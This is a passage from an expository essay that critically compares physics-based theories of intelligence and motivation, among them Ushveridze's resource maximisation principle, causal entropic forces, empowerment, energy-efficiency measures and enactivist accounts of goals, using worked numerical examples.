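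His remedy is to alternate two kinds of planning. The robot guesses how fuel is distributed in its neighbourhood and plans a path to a temporary destination there. It then follows the next step rule until it arrives, and repeats the cycle. The better it predicts, the larger the neighbourhood it can plan for and the more fuel it saves. Planning further ahead does increase the gain in the example. A robot that plans only three units ahead, with a free end each time, gains 4.5 in the first half and 18 in the second, a total of 22.5, compared with the 36 available to a robot that plans for all six. But Ushveridze gives no rule for choosing the temporary destination or how far ahead to plan, and those choices determine the first step.

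Maximising the total can also conflict with staying alive. The robot with the best total starts at a speed of 6 and runs a deficit that reaches 14.9 units before its income catches up. If it started with only 10 units, it would run out within the first unit of time. J measures only the final total, so survival has to be added as a separate condition, which is awkward for a theory that derives motivation from the need to survive. Ushveridze adds such a condition when he discusses businesses, which need enough starting capital to keep the balance positive throughout.

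Along any path that obeys the rule, the rate of consumption plus the rate of spending stays constant, just as a thrown ball's total energy does. Ushveridze suggests that a business could monitor the corresponding sum and treat a high, steady value as a sign of health. In the example (last column of the table), the sum is steady for all four robots, including the one that loses 72 units. It is highest for the robot that overshoots and gains only a quarter of the possible total. A steady sum therefore confirms that a robot followed the rule, but doesn't show whether it chose a good destination.

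### Stationary paths and best paths

Paths that satisfy the equation of motion make J stationary, but not necessarily maximal. When V = x, such a path does maximise J between its endpoints, because any deviation that keeps those endpoints fixed lowers J by half the integral of the deviation's squared speed.

On other ground, the path taken may not maximise J, which is the action with its sign reversed. Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When action is not least*, show that for short enough paths the action is a minimum, so J is a maximum. For most kinds of potential energy, the action becomes a saddle point on longer paths, meaning that some nearby paths have more action and others have less. The change comes at the kinetic focus, the first point where the path meets a neighbouring path that left the same start at a very slightly different speed.

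Gray and Taylor illustrate this with a line drawn on a globe from the north pole along a meridian. It is the shortest route to any point it reaches before the south pole. If the line continues past the south pole, it still bends neither left nor right, but a rubber band laid along it would slip sideways to a shorter route. Gray and Taylor add that mistakes about this are common, and that Lagrange made one, as they did in earlier articles.

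One of their examples, a star that oscillates through the plane of a galaxy, has the same mathematics as a robot on ground that gets richer in both directions from a barren point, so that V = |x|. If the robot starts at the barren point and must return after six units of time, it can spend all six on the right, which gains 9, or spend three on the right and then three on the left, which gains 2.25. Both routes obey the next step rule throughout and have the same start, destination and duration. The second route passes its kinetic focus after four units, so its total is stationary but not the largest.

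If V = x²/2, there may be no largest total at all. A particle with this potential energy swings back and forth with a period of 2π, or about 6.28 units of time. Consider a robot that starts at zero, travels out to a distance a and returns after time T, following half of a sine wave. Its total is

J = (T/4)(1 − π²/T²) a².

For T = 3, this is about −0.07a², so the robot does best to stay where it is. For T = 6, it is about 1.09a², so a trip out to 10 gains 109 units, a trip out to 100 gains about 10,900, and the gain has no upper limit. The sign changes at T = π, half a period. Yet the only path that obeys the next step rule and returns the robot to zero after six units of time stays at zero throughout and gains nothing. No real terrain holds unlimited fuel, so the infinite gain is an artefact of the chosen V, but the gap between 2.25 and 9 on the other terrain does not depend on unlimited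 fuel.

A pendulum making small swings is also a case of V = x²/2, and Ushveridze includes the pendulum among the systems his principle covers. He argues that the principle applies automatically to closed mechanical systems if one relabels potential energy as consumption and kinetic energy as spending, and replaces the minimum with a maximum. But the pendulum's actual motion maximises J only over times shorter than one swing from side to side.

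He could instead claim only that systems follow stationary paths, which is how *Physics of Learning* (2025) words a similar proposal about learning algorithms. But that would weaken his account of motivation, because a need for fuel gives a robot a reason to prefer a gain of 9 to a gain of 2.25, but no reason to prefer a stationary total to a larger one.

### Empty ground and friction

Ushveridze says that collecting fuel empties each place and forces the robot to move on. But in the formula, V depends only on position, so collecting fuel never lowers it. A robot parked at position 18 could collect 18 units of fuel per unit of time for ever. The robot that returns to its start collects 9 units each way over the same ground. If the fuel were gone on the way back, its net total would drop from 9 to zero.

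Letting V depend on where the robot has already been would fix this. But the local rule would then no longer be enough, because the robot would need a record of its route as well as its last two positions. The problem matters because the argument that an Autonomous Turing Machine needs curiosity relied on the machine using up its fuel, which the law of motion leaves out.

Friction causes a different problem. Galley (2012), in *The classical mechanics of non-conservative systems*, points out that the standard principle fixes both the start and the end of a path, although physicists solve the resulting equations from the start alone. When he eliminates one of two coupled oscillators from the action in the usual way, the equation for the other depends on the future as well as the past and cannot describe a loss of energy. To include friction, he uses two copies of the path, adds a function that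 links them, and requires them to agree at the end without specifying their final state. In his example of an object slowed by a fluid, the two copies cancel on the path the object actually takes, so the action there is zero and the object has no surplus to maximise.

This affects the claim that the principle covers physical systems in general. It does not directly affect the robot, because J accounts for the robot's fuel, not the mechanical action of its body. If spending depends only on speed, the principle makes acceleration the product of a function of position and a function of speed. The acceleration of a pendulum with air resistance is the sum of a gravity term and a drag term, so no choice of U(x) and A(x′) reproduces it.

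Ushveridze (2024), in *Understanding Learning through the Lens of Dynamical Invariants*, includes friction. A system pushed by a force F while moving at velocity v gains energy at the rate Fv − γv², where γ measures friction. It can gain energy only by moving in step with the force, which he compares to a learner matching its actions to the pattern in its data. The rate of gain is largest at v = F/(2γ), so the system needs neither a destination nor a special first step. This law differs from the robot's because it sets the system's velocity rather than its acceleration.

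### Is the principle trivial?

Ushveridze applies the principle widely. An animal consumes food and spends it on hunting. A brain consumes information by perceiving and spends it on looking for more. A business consumes revenue and spends it on delivering its product, and an engine consumes gas and spends it on pushing a piston. Even a pendulum "consumes" potential energy as it swings away from the middle and "spends" it on the way back. He also mentions hurricanes and stars.

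A critic can object that the principle is so flexible that it would fit any behaviour. Suppose someone films a robot that starts from rest and accelerates steadily to the right. Its path fits the principle exactly if the ground gets steadily poorer in fuel to the right, with V = −x. An observer who infers the fuel from the path can always find a suitable V if the robot never visits the same place twice.

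The objection is a little too strong. With V fixed and the cost equal to mv²/2, the robot must have the same acceleration every time it passes a given place, and a film could show that it does not. But Ushveridze's general formula lets an observer explain away the mismatch by adding variables to the state x or derivatives to A. To make the principle testable, someone has to measure U and A before watching the behaviour, as biologists fix a currency before modelling foraging.

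The meaning of "resource" also shifts away from energy. For a business, Ushveridze treats money as the resource, and J becomes cumulative profit. Amounts of money can at least be added up, as joules can. The emotional and mental resources he introduces for music and physical theories have no unit, so there is no J to maximise for them.

The first of his three replies is that nobody asks who solves the problem in mechanics, whereas an autonomous system has to solve its own. The second is that physicists take the energy functions as given, whereas an autonomous system may have to learn U and build A from scratch. These replies do separate a robot from a pendulum, which can swing without estimating distant ground. But the difference lies in learning and planning, which the formula for J doesn't describe. If a system's intelligence lies in how it finds a good path, then maximising a total, which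 Ushveridze says pendulums also do, is not what makes it intelligent.

The second reply also makes the principle harder to test. A system that has not yet learned U will often take a poor path, so the principle no longer predicts what the system will do and instead becomes a standard for what it should do given full knowledge. An observer can then attribute any departure from the best path to ignorance, unless they established beforehand what the system knew.

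The third reply is that every resource is directly or indirectly linked to the physical energy on which individual or social survival depends. This is plausible, since an animal or a business without energy soon stops. But the link does not determine how much energy a given amount of another resource is worth. A shop that lights its window all night to attract customers loses energy but may make money, so maximising energy and maximising money can require opposite decisions. The reply supports the claim that energy constrains whatever people and businesses do, but it does not show that they are maximising energy when they pursue profit or listen to music.

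*The Semantic Least-Energy Principle* (2026) provides something like an exchange rate. It takes a weighted sum of several kinds of utility, subtracts an energy cost and requires the integral of the result to be stationary. Each kind of utility has a required average level, and its weight is zero if the system exceeds that level. One formula can then handle several resources at once, but the required levels are inputs, much like the robot's destination.

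The similarity to physics is weaker support than it looks. Ushveridze also derives an expression like the action of a relativistic particle from his engine. He assumes that the tape's cells are almost random and that the engine is set close to fifty-fifty, so both divergences in the work formula are small. The yield per cell is then 2kT(p² − q²), where p and q are the distances of the cell's division and the engine's setting from one half. He treats p and q as rates of change, adds a term for the flywheel, and obtains the relativistic formula, with time corresponding to consumption and distance to spending. But almost any smooth quantity whose minimum is zero is roughly quadratic near that minimum, so the difference between two such quantities will look like p² − q² whether or not it has anything to do with space and time.

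Ushveridze asks whether the relativistic result is a coincidence. More generally, he offers two explanations for why the mathematics of intelligence resembles that of physics. Nature may be more unified than physicists think, or people may describe both subjects alike because they use the same brain for both. He favours the second, which would make the resemblance evidence about how people build theories, not evidence for a common law for robots and particles. *Physics of Information Geometry* (2026) derives a "least action" rule for changing beliefs, but explicitly uses the phrase for the structure of the mathematics, not for Newtonian motion.

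In his later paper, Ushveridze is also more cautious about motivation. He describes the word as a metaphor for certain physical processes in an open system as it interacts with its environment. This fits the description claim, since an observer can calculate the best path for a robot without attributing any desire to it. But it leaves unexplained most of what the 2016 lectures were meant to explain, which was why a machine would need to learn for its own sake.

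## Which quantity is optimised? Rival physical accounts

In Ushveridze's principle, the aim is a surplus of the resource, and consuming the resource counts against that aim. Other physical-resource accounts optimise a different quantity, and in some of them consumption is the aim.

A simple machine that lifts a weight shows how much the choice of quantity matters. A steady force drives it, and the machine's speed is proportional to the part of the force that the weight doesn't cancel. If the force and the top speed are both 1, a weight w slows the machine to 1 − w. In each unit of time, the machine draws 1 − w units of energy, turns w(1 − w) of them into work and loses (1 − w)² as heat.

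| Weight | Energy drawn | Work done | Lost as heat | Share turned into work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 90% |

To get the most work from each unit of fuel, an engineer should make the weight nearly balance the force, although the machine will then hardly move. To get the most work per hour, the weight should be half the force, which loses half the energy. The machine uses up fuel fastest with no weight on it, but then it does no useful work.

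### Spending as the aim

Alfred Lotka, and later Howard Odum, held that natural selection favours living things that do the most work per hour, even if they waste a lot of energy. Ecologists call this the maximum power principle.

Maximising power is close to Ushveridze's view. If v is the machine's speed, the work done per unit of time is v − v², which is income minus a cost that grows with the square of the speed. His robot's total has the same form, and the robot with the largest gain also spent half of the fuel it collected. Both results depend on assuming that the cost grows this way. Under that assumption, maximising a surplus over a fixed time is the same problem as maximising power, and both differ from using fuel sparingly.

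Anttila and Annila (2011), in *Natural games*, make a claim that really is opposed to his. They hold that systems of every kind, from molecules to nations, use up free energy as quickly as possible. Their aim is to give game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, a single payoff that applies to all players. They propose the rate at which entropy increases:

dS/dt = −(1/T) Σ (dN/dt) A.

Here N is the amount of some asset, such as food, money or goods, and A is the free energy that drives a transaction producing it. A is negative when the transaction can go ahead. Anttila and Annila assume that each asset changes in proportion to this driving force, dN/dt = −σA/kT, where σ describes how effective the available mechanism is. For one kind of transaction, the payoff is then σA²/kT². If a better means of trading doubles σ, the payoff doubles, whereas doubling A quadruples it. Because A² is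 never negative, entropy rises until no free energy is left to drive a transaction. They identify this end point with the equilibrium of a game, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

Anttila and Annila report no experiment or simulation of their own. Their most concrete support is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. People reject offers less often when the sums are larger. Anttila and Annila object that classical game theory usually ignores how much the players own, whereas in their formula a player's possessions affect the driving force. But refusing a large sum also costs more money, so an economist can explain the result without entropy.

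The main weakness is the step from "entropy increases" to "entropy increases as fast as possible", because the second law supports only the first claim. Sugar can sit in a bowl for years, even though reacting with the air would release a great deal of free energy. Anttila and Annila can answer that no mechanism for the reaction is available, so σ is close to zero. But then the available mechanisms determine the behaviour, and someone has to list them before the principle predicts anything.

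The crow poses the same kind of problem. A crow that drops whelks from the height that uses the least energy consumes free energy more slowly than it could. A defender might say that the energy saved goes into raising more crows, which together consume more. But the principle would then be about generations instead of minutes, and "as soon as possible" leaves the timescale open. Anttila and Annila themselves point out that an especially effective strategy can consume assets faster than the surroundings replace them, after which the system must retreat. So the fastest consumption now may mean less consumption overall.

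They also concede that putting an energy value on every option may be difficult, and suggest that a strategy's current value can be inferred statistically from behaviour. This makes the payoff as hard to test as a foraging currency chosen after the fact. Their entropy is a physical quantity when the assets are fuels or chemicals, but for money or information it needs the same exchange rate that is missing from Ushveridze's wider principle.

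Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, combines large effects outside the agent with economy inside it. He defines intelligence as

χ = W/I,

where I is the amount of information that the agent processes irreversibly, and W is what he calls causal work. To find W, one adds up all the free energy that the surroundings lose over some period, then subtracts what they would have lost if the agent had stayed passive. The subtraction ensures that nobody earns credit for watching a landslide. Fagan generalises free energy to cover other conserved quantities besides energy, but the structure of the ratio stays the same.

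Someone who drops a match into a tonne of dry firewood releases about 16 billion joules. If we count only one bit of irreversible processing (0.69 in the natural units that Fagan uses), χ is about 23 billion joules per unit of information. If someone puts out a fire that would otherwise have burned the same woodpile, the surroundings lose less free energy than if that person had done nothing, so W is negative and the firefighter's raw score is below zero, far lower than the arsonist's.

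Fagan deals with such cases by adding a goal-directed version of the measure, which keeps only the part of W relevant to a task. He describes the goals as "externally specified". The goal-directed version is more sensible, but whoever specifies the goal then defines success.

Fagan's derivations also offer little evidence about behaviour. One applies his framework to the double-slit experiment, where a detector that records a particle's path destroys the interference pattern. He recovers the standard equation for this loss by choosing the form of dissipation that the standard theory requires. The result shows that the framework is compatible with quantum mechanics, but it does not test whether χ identifies intelligent agents.

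### Keeping options open

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, leave fuel out and look at possible futures. For each state x of a system, they consider all the paths it could follow over a fixed period. The causal entropy of x is

S(x) = −Σ q log q,

where q is the probability of each path starting from x (for continuous motion, the sum becomes an integral). They propose that intelligent behaviour results from a force that pushes a system in the direction in which this entropy rises.

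Their simulations attracted a lot of attention. Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* describes software that moved a cart to keep a rod upright on top of it and, in another test, used one object as a tool to get a second object out of a bin. Nobody had programmed it to do either. An upright rod can still fall either way or stay up, whereas a fallen rod has far fewer possible futures, so a force towards more varied futures should keep the rod upright. Wissner-Gross told the reporter that the software determines its own objective.

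Ordinary thermodynamics does include entropic forces. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its molecules have more possible arrangements when it is slack, and the force equals the temperature times the rate at which entropy changes with length. By the same rule, if rolling one metre doubled the number of the cart's possible futures, the force at room temperature would be kT ln 2 per metre, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ newtons, which is too small to move a cart. In a real machine, a computer would have to work out the possible futures and a motor would have to do the pushing, and both use energy that causal entropy leaves out. Live Science mentions that the proposal requires a system to predict its futures very quickly, and a caption in Hewitt (2013), *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces*, attributes the balanced rod to "a modified version of thermodynamics".

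*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) applies the causal entropic principle to groups of moving agents, and presents it as an assertion about our knowledge of a system's future path. The modeller doesn't know which of the available paths an agent will take, so gives them all the same probability. The resulting entropy measures the modeller's uncertainty over those paths. It has no independent check comparable to the one for thermodynamic entropy, where a change shows up as a measurable amount of heat at a measurable temperature.

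Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, raises the more damaging objection that the force should be zero in the simplest demonstrations. For example, a token might move along a row of five squares, with a fair coin deciding at each step whether it goes left or right. If the token can only move inwards from an end square, the entropy of its two-step path is 2 bits starting from the middle square, 1.5 bits from the squares on either side and 1 bit from the ends. A causal entropic force would push it towards the middle. But if the token bounces off the wall, so that from an end square it is equally likely to move inwards or stay where it is, every step contributes one bit wherever the token is. Paths from all five squares then have the same entropy, and the force disappears.

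Kappen proves more generally that the causal entropy is the same everywhere if the random noise is the same everywhere and the probabilities of the next step depend only on the present state. The entropy of a path is then the sum of the entropies of its steps, each of which depends only on the strength of the noise. He argues that the examples in the 2013 paper all have uniform noise, and that their walls, where collisions lose no energy, act like the bouncing walls. He thinks his proof might not apply to the tool-use and cooperation examples if they involve variables hidden from the observer, but that this exception doesn't extend to the rod-balancing one.

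Kappen also considers continuous time. The path entropy then becomes infinite, so one has to compare the system's motion with some reference motion. This comparison does depend on the starting state and may account for the force that Wissner-Gross and Freer reported, but they did not specify a reference. Their simulated cart did balance its rod, but by Kappen's argument their stated formula doesn't explain why.

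Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had proposed a related quantity, empowerment, in 2005. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, give the formula as

empowerment = max I(A; O),

where A is a sequence of actions, O is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, I is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. When actions have certain results, this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes that the agent can bring about.

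A machine on the same five squares might make two moves, each left, right or stay. It can reach all five squares from the middle (log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits), four from a square next to the middle (2 bits) and three from an end (1.58 bits). Bouncing off the walls doesn't change these values, because pushing against a wall doesn't lead to any new squares. Kappen's objection therefore doesn't apply to empowerment.

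The two quantities also differ in how chance affects them. If a passenger cannot steer a raft that is equally likely to land at any of eight places, the entropy of the outcomes is 3 bits, but the passenger's empowerment is zero. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) shows that one form of generalised empowerment amounts to a version of causal entropic forcing in which the agent chooses only its first action and, when planning, ignores any variability it cannot control.

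Empowerment has drawbacks as a theory of behaviour. It measures what an agent could do, so a machine that simply maximised it would roll to the middle of its row and stay there, never using the options it had kept open. The preference for the middle also depends on the horizon and the sensor. With four moves instead of two, the machine can reach all five squares from anywhere, so no position is better than another. If the machine can detect only whether it is on the rightmost square, two moves give it 1 bit from the middle square or any square to its right, and 0 bits from the other two.

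The machine's sensors are physical, but the modeller often chooses the horizon and the resolution at which two outcomes count as different. Takahashi and Hayashi ask researchers to report these choices and hold them fixed when comparing systems. The result is in bits and doesn't determine an amount of energy. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, make the same criticism of empowerment and several related measures, which express the benefits of information without explicitly including the energy it requires.

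An agent that used its options would not stay parked in the middle like that machine. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as much as possible of the space of future actions and states. They find that the entropy of action-state paths is the only measure of occupancy that is additive and has several other intuitive properties. This entropy is the sum, over all future steps, of the uncertainty in which action the agent takes and the uncertainty in which state follows.

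Energy still matters in this account, as a means of occupying path space. For example, a robot might pick one of four movements at random each hour, which is worth 2 bits, and have a battery that lasts three hours. If it wanders until the battery runs out, its total is 6 bits. If it spends the first hour going straight to a charger that will power it for the rest of a ten-hour day, it gets nothing for that hour and 18 bits for the other nine. A robot that maximises its total will therefore recharge, even though it gets no reward for recharging. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues treat rewards in general the same way, as the means of occupying path space. In their simulations, agents with this single aim behave in ways that resemble dancing, hide-and-seek and a basic form of altruism.

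In Ushveridze's account, exploration is a way to get fuel, whereas here a system needs fuel so that it can keep exploring. A hungry animal looking for food fits both accounts. They predict different behaviour when an animal has plenty of energy and no prospect of running short, because a drive to occupy paths would keep it moving and a drive for surplus would not.

But the total depends on how finely the modeller divides up the actions. If the robot has an arm with sixteen positions that it can choose between each hour, worth 4 bits, the best policy is to sit by the charger and wave the arm. If the modeller merges those sixteen positions into one action called "wave", the robot does better by walking around. Only the list of actions has changed, not the robot's body or its energy use. Basing the list on what the robot's motors can do would make it less arbitrary, but still no physical law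 makes an hour of waving worth more than an hour of walking.

### Output per unit of energy

A more modest use of physics is to measure how efficiently a system uses energy. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) divides the power a system uses by a score for its intelligence. The score is a weighted sum of the system's performance on a list of tasks, with 0 for failure and 1 for success. Perrier adapts it from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence measure, which covers all computable environments and gives more weight to simple ones, but is impossible to calculate in practice.

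Suppose two machines each use 100 watts. The first scores 0.9 at sorting parcels and 0.1 at conversation, while the second scores 0.3 and 0.8. If the two tasks are weighted equally, the machines' total scores are 0.5 and 0.55, so they use 200 and 182 watts per unit of intelligence and the second is more efficient. If sorting has a weight of 0.8 and conversation 0.2, the figures become 135 and 250, and the first is more efficient. Neither machine's power use has changed, so the ranking depends on the weights someone gave to the tasks. *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026) improves the accounting by separating the hardware a system learns on from the hardware it runs on, but it keeps a fixed score of the same kind.

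Perrier also derives a minimum for the ratio,

watts per intelligence ≥ F kT ln 2/(ατ),

where τ is the running time and F measures how far the hardware exceeds the Landauer bound. The last quantity, α, is the largest score a system can earn per irreversible operation. The derivation assumes that such a limit exists, and this is doubtful. A slow enough machine built from reversible gates, like those in Ushveridze's Autonomous Turing Machine, might do well on the tasks with hardly any irreversible operations. Perrier's reason for the assumption is that planning involves comparing possible histories and overwriting memory. He acknowledges that it is unclear how widely this applies.

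Under Perrier's assumption, a machine that performed no irreversible operations could not score above zero. Fagan's ratio, χ, has the opposite problem, because it grows without limit as the amount of irreversible processing shrinks and is undefined when that amount is zero.

Takahashi and Hayashi propose separate ratios for learning and control rather than a single score for intelligence. They measure learning as the bits of new structure an agent has stored about its environment, divided by the energy used. They call the stored structure "epiplexity". For control, they divide the information that passes from actions to later observations, as in empowerment, by the energy those actions are expected to use, and take the largest value of this ratio.

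Takahashi and Hayashi illustrate learning with two language models (systems that predict text) from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion adjustable parameters. Since the true structure of language is unavailable, they use the gain in compression as a substitute. On a standard test, the smaller model needs 3.44 bits to encode each token (a word or part of a word), and the larger one needs 2.98. Over a billion tokens, this saves about 450 million bits. They estimate that training the larger model took 4.4 billion joules more, so the saving was roughly 0.1 bits per extra joule. The Landauer bound would allow more than 10²¹ times as much at room temperature, so the bound places no practical limit on such a system at present.

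The figure of 0.1 bits per joule depends on the length of the test. On a test of a trillion tokens, the same two models with the same training would give 100 bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that the number is convention-dependent and intend their ratios for comparisons under fixed conventions.

They also prove that the ratio can be made arbitrarily large if blank memory isn't counted as a resource. A machine that starts with a blank memory can copy any number of bits into it while releasing arbitrarily little heat, provided it works slowly. Mandal and Jarzynski's engine uses the same resource, in the form of a blank tape.

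Even with honest accounting, efficiency is a poor aim for a whole system. Takahashi and Hayashi show that each additional joule of training usually yields less compression than the one before. A developer who cared only about bits per joule would therefore stop training early and keep a weak model, much as the weight-lifting machine is most efficient when it hardly moves. They add that storing a lot of structure doesn't guarantee success at any goal. The benchmark's designer also chooses the environment whose structure counts, and so decides what is worth learning.

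One could define intelligence without a ratio, as the adaptive control of energy through information. This separates intelligence from power, since a flood moves a great deal of energy without directing it. But the definition doesn't specify what the energy is supposed to achieve, which one has to know to judge whether a system controls it well.

Chen and Prokopenko come closest to defining a ratio entirely in physical terms. They divide a group's gain in order by the work needed to change a control variable, such as temperature. Their main example is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. They show that the ratio grows without limit at the critical point, where the grid is on the border between order and disorder. They suggest that flocks, ant colonies and brains may settle near such points because the gain in order per unit of work is greatest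 there.

One can calculate this ratio without choosing a task, which is also why it can be very large for a piece of iron. Chen and Prokopenko use it to explain collective behaviour and do not claim that it defines intelligence. Excluding the iron requires a way to distinguish useful order from other order. Djordjevic proposes one, and accepts that its standard of survival or success is "a parameter of the framework, not something derived from physics alone".

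## The objection that goals are left out

Critics object that physical-resource accounts leave out goals, and Djordjevic admits something close to this: physics alone does not supply a standard of success. Two ways of opening the same whelk can be ranked by the energy they use, but opening a whelk cannot be ranked against building a nest in this way unless the energy total is itself what matters. The objection therefore depends on how a theory uses the resource. If the resource is only something to use sparingly, someone has to supply the goal separately, as Ushveridze had to tell his robot where to finish. If the goal is a surplus of the resource, the theory does supply a goal, but its defenders have to show that creatures have that goal.

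### The cost of a choice

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat the resource as a penalty for deliberation, which they subtract from the value of a good outcome. To show why, they describe an antelope choosing which way to run from a predator. If it considered every possible path, the predator would eat it before it finished.

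Ortega and Braun model the effort of settling an uncertain outcome on a molecule in a box. A piston that squeezes the molecule into a fraction p of the box does at least −kT ln p of work. Setting a coin, a door or a train to one position also settles an uncertain outcome, but the work per bit is different for each, so they leave the effort per bit as a free parameter. They assume that the effort depends only on how probable the outcome was, that the efforts of successive steps add up, and that less probable outcomes take more effort. From this they prove that the effort is proportional to minus the logarithm of the probability.

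A decision-maker starts with a probability p₀ of choosing each option, and deliberation changes these probabilities to p. The best p is the one that maximises

Σ p U − (1/β) Σ p ln(p/p₀),

where U is the utility of an option, meaning its worth to the decision-maker. The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from p₀, and 1/β converts it into units of utility. The solution makes p proportional to p₀ exp(βU).

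Suppose two options have utilities 1 and 0, the starting odds are even and β is 2. The decision-maker picks the better option 88 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.33 nats (one bit is 0.69 nats), which carries a penalty of 0.16 units of utility and leaves a net value of 0.72. Tossing a coin would carry no penalty but yield only 0.5, while always picking the better option would yield 1 minus 0.35, or 0.65. With this penalty, it is worth accepting a mistake about one time in eight.

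Swapping the utilities makes the second option worth 1 and the first worth nothing. The decision-maker then picks the second option 88 per cent of the time, and deliberation again uses 0.33 nats. Someone who measured only this quantity could work out how far deliberation had moved the odds, but not towards which option.

With uneven starting odds, the information needed does depend on the option. If the decision-maker begins with a 90 per cent chance of taking the first option, moving to an 88 per cent chance of the first takes 0.002 nats, while moving to an 88 per cent chance of the second takes 1.68. This difference reflects the decision-maker's habits, not what either option is worth. A system that only minimised this information would never depart from its starting odds.

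Observing a decision-maker's choices as well as its resource use helps to identify its goals, but still leaves some doubt. Ortega and Braun allow β to be negative, which describes an "anti-rational" decision-maker that tends towards the worst option. With β at −2 and utilities of 1 and 0, it makes the same choices as one with β at 2 and utilities of 0 and 1. An observer can infer the utilities only by assuming that the decision-maker is trying to do well.

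Ortega and Braun never claim to derive goals, so this is not a fault in their theory. They call U an "imposed gain (or loss)" and work out how a limited decision-maker should respond to it. A defender of the stronger view can set U equal to the energy each option yields. Both terms are then in joules, and the goal is an energy surplus.

### What is good for an engine

Ushveridze replies that choosing an engine already defines good and bad for the system that has it. Ushveridze proposes calling a state good, or true, for an engine that gains energy from it, and bad, or false, for an engine that loses energy. On this view, values exist only relative to a system, and two systems with different engines may hold opposite values.

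His work formula shows how this could happen. On a tape where nine atoms in ten are on the left, the matched engine gains 0.37 kT per cell, while its mirror image, set for nine in ten on the right, loses 1.39 kT per cell. If nine in ten are on the right instead, the two figures change places. An atom on the left is therefore good for one engine and bad for the other. This difference in value is physical and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because one flywheel speeds up and the other stops.

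But the reply doesn't explain why a system has one engine rather than the other. On a lopsided tape, the matched engine yields more, but that explains why the system has it only if something builds or keeps engines because of their yield. If the tape has equally long runs of 0s and 1s, neither engine has an advantage, so yield cannot explain which one the system has.

The definition also assumes that gaining energy is good. Ushveridze also describes a generator, which reverses the process, using work to put each atom into a known compartment. A generator that works properly loses energy at every cell. A refrigerator also uses energy to do its job, so by this standard it would be better to leave it unplugged. Ushveridze could reply that these machines are not autonomous, and that an autonomous machine that keeps losing energy will stop. This is true, but then energy is good because it keeps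 the machine running, so the standard has become continued operation.

A system can also benefit from something without having it as a goal. An engine with a fixed setting makes the same strokes on every tape and never adjusts to an obstacle, so it benefits from atoms on the left without pursuing them. The Autonomous Turing Machine comes closer to having a goal, because an error changes where it moves next.

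### Self-maintenance as a source of norms

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) base goals on a system's continued operation. They use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for the simplest cases, and argue that neither can come from universal laws alone, because a bacterium can fail to reach food in a way that a planet cannot fail to obey gravity. They describe a living cell as a network of chemical processes, each of which would run down without the others. Some conditions let the network continue and others destroy it, so the cell's own organisation sets a standard that the cell can meet or miss, whether or not anyone is watching.

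On one definition, an agent is a self-sustaining system that regulates its exchanges with its surroundings according to norms set by what it needs to keep existing. A bacterium that swims towards nutrients is an agent in this sense. When a mother cat keeps her kitten warm, the warmth satisfies one of the kitten's norms, but the kitten is not the agent in that exchange because the mother does the regulating. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but it isn't an action because it follows no norm.

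Barandiaran and colleagues consider using energy to decide what counts as an action, and find that it gives the wrong answer in some cases. A bird gliding towards a target makes only small movements and gets most of its motion from the wind, yet it is clearly acting. They therefore ask instead whether a system modulates its exchanges with the environment, even if most of the energy comes from outside.

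Viability norms also differ in form, since they usually require a quantity to stay within limits, whereas the resource maximisation principle favours the largest possible total. Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013), in *Hedonic Value*, built a simulated agent with such limits. Its nutrition and stamina fall unless it eats and rests. Each has an ideal level, and the agent stops working if either leaves its set range. The reward for eating depends on how much the agent needs food.

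Suppose the ideal level of nutrition is 1 and a meal adds 0.3. The meal takes an agent at 0.5 to 0.8, which is closer to the ideal, but takes an agent at 0.9 to 1.2, which is further from it. It helps the first agent and sets back the second, though both take in the same energy. Cos and colleagues found that how an agent adjusts its rewards to its needs strongly affects how well it adapts and how stable its internal levels remain.

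A defender of the resource maximisation principle can answer that too much fat is a burden to carry, and that overheating or poison would stop an animal from taking in energy. Over a long enough period, an animal that maximised its surplus would therefore avoid these things too. This removes much of the disagreement, but the two standards still conflict when the largest total requires risking death. Ushveridze's robot, for instance, could run out of fuel partway along its best route.

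The harder problem for self-maintenance is to explain why continuing is good for the system. A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it. Barandiaran and colleagues can deny that the flame is an agent, since it doesn't regulate its supply when the wax runs low. But few people think that going out is bad for a flame, and adding a regulator wouldn't obviously change that. Barrett argues in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* that there is a "problematic ambiguity" in how enactivists define value and normativity.

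In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) argues that in autonomous systems far from equilibrium, norms take the place of laws and goals take the place of equilibria. This is nearly the reverse of Anttila and Annila's view, in which players in a game move towards an equilibrium where no free energy is left to drive them. A living thing that reached thermodynamic equilibrium would be dead, so equilibrium is a poor candidate for its goal.

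### Goals that a designer chooses

A designer can also give a system a particular goal. In their simulation, Cos and colleagues chose the ideal levels and the limits. They also gave the agent a third variable, restlessness, which it tries to control in much the same way as nutrition, although its survival doesn't depend on restlessness.

Barandiaran and colleagues would not accept this as a norm of the agent's own, since an observer or designer has imposed it. The dispute is over whether having a goal depends on how a system responds to a disturbance or on what happens to the system if it fails. A thermostat has a goal by the first test, because it switches the heating on when a room gets cold, but not by the second, because a cold room does it no harm.

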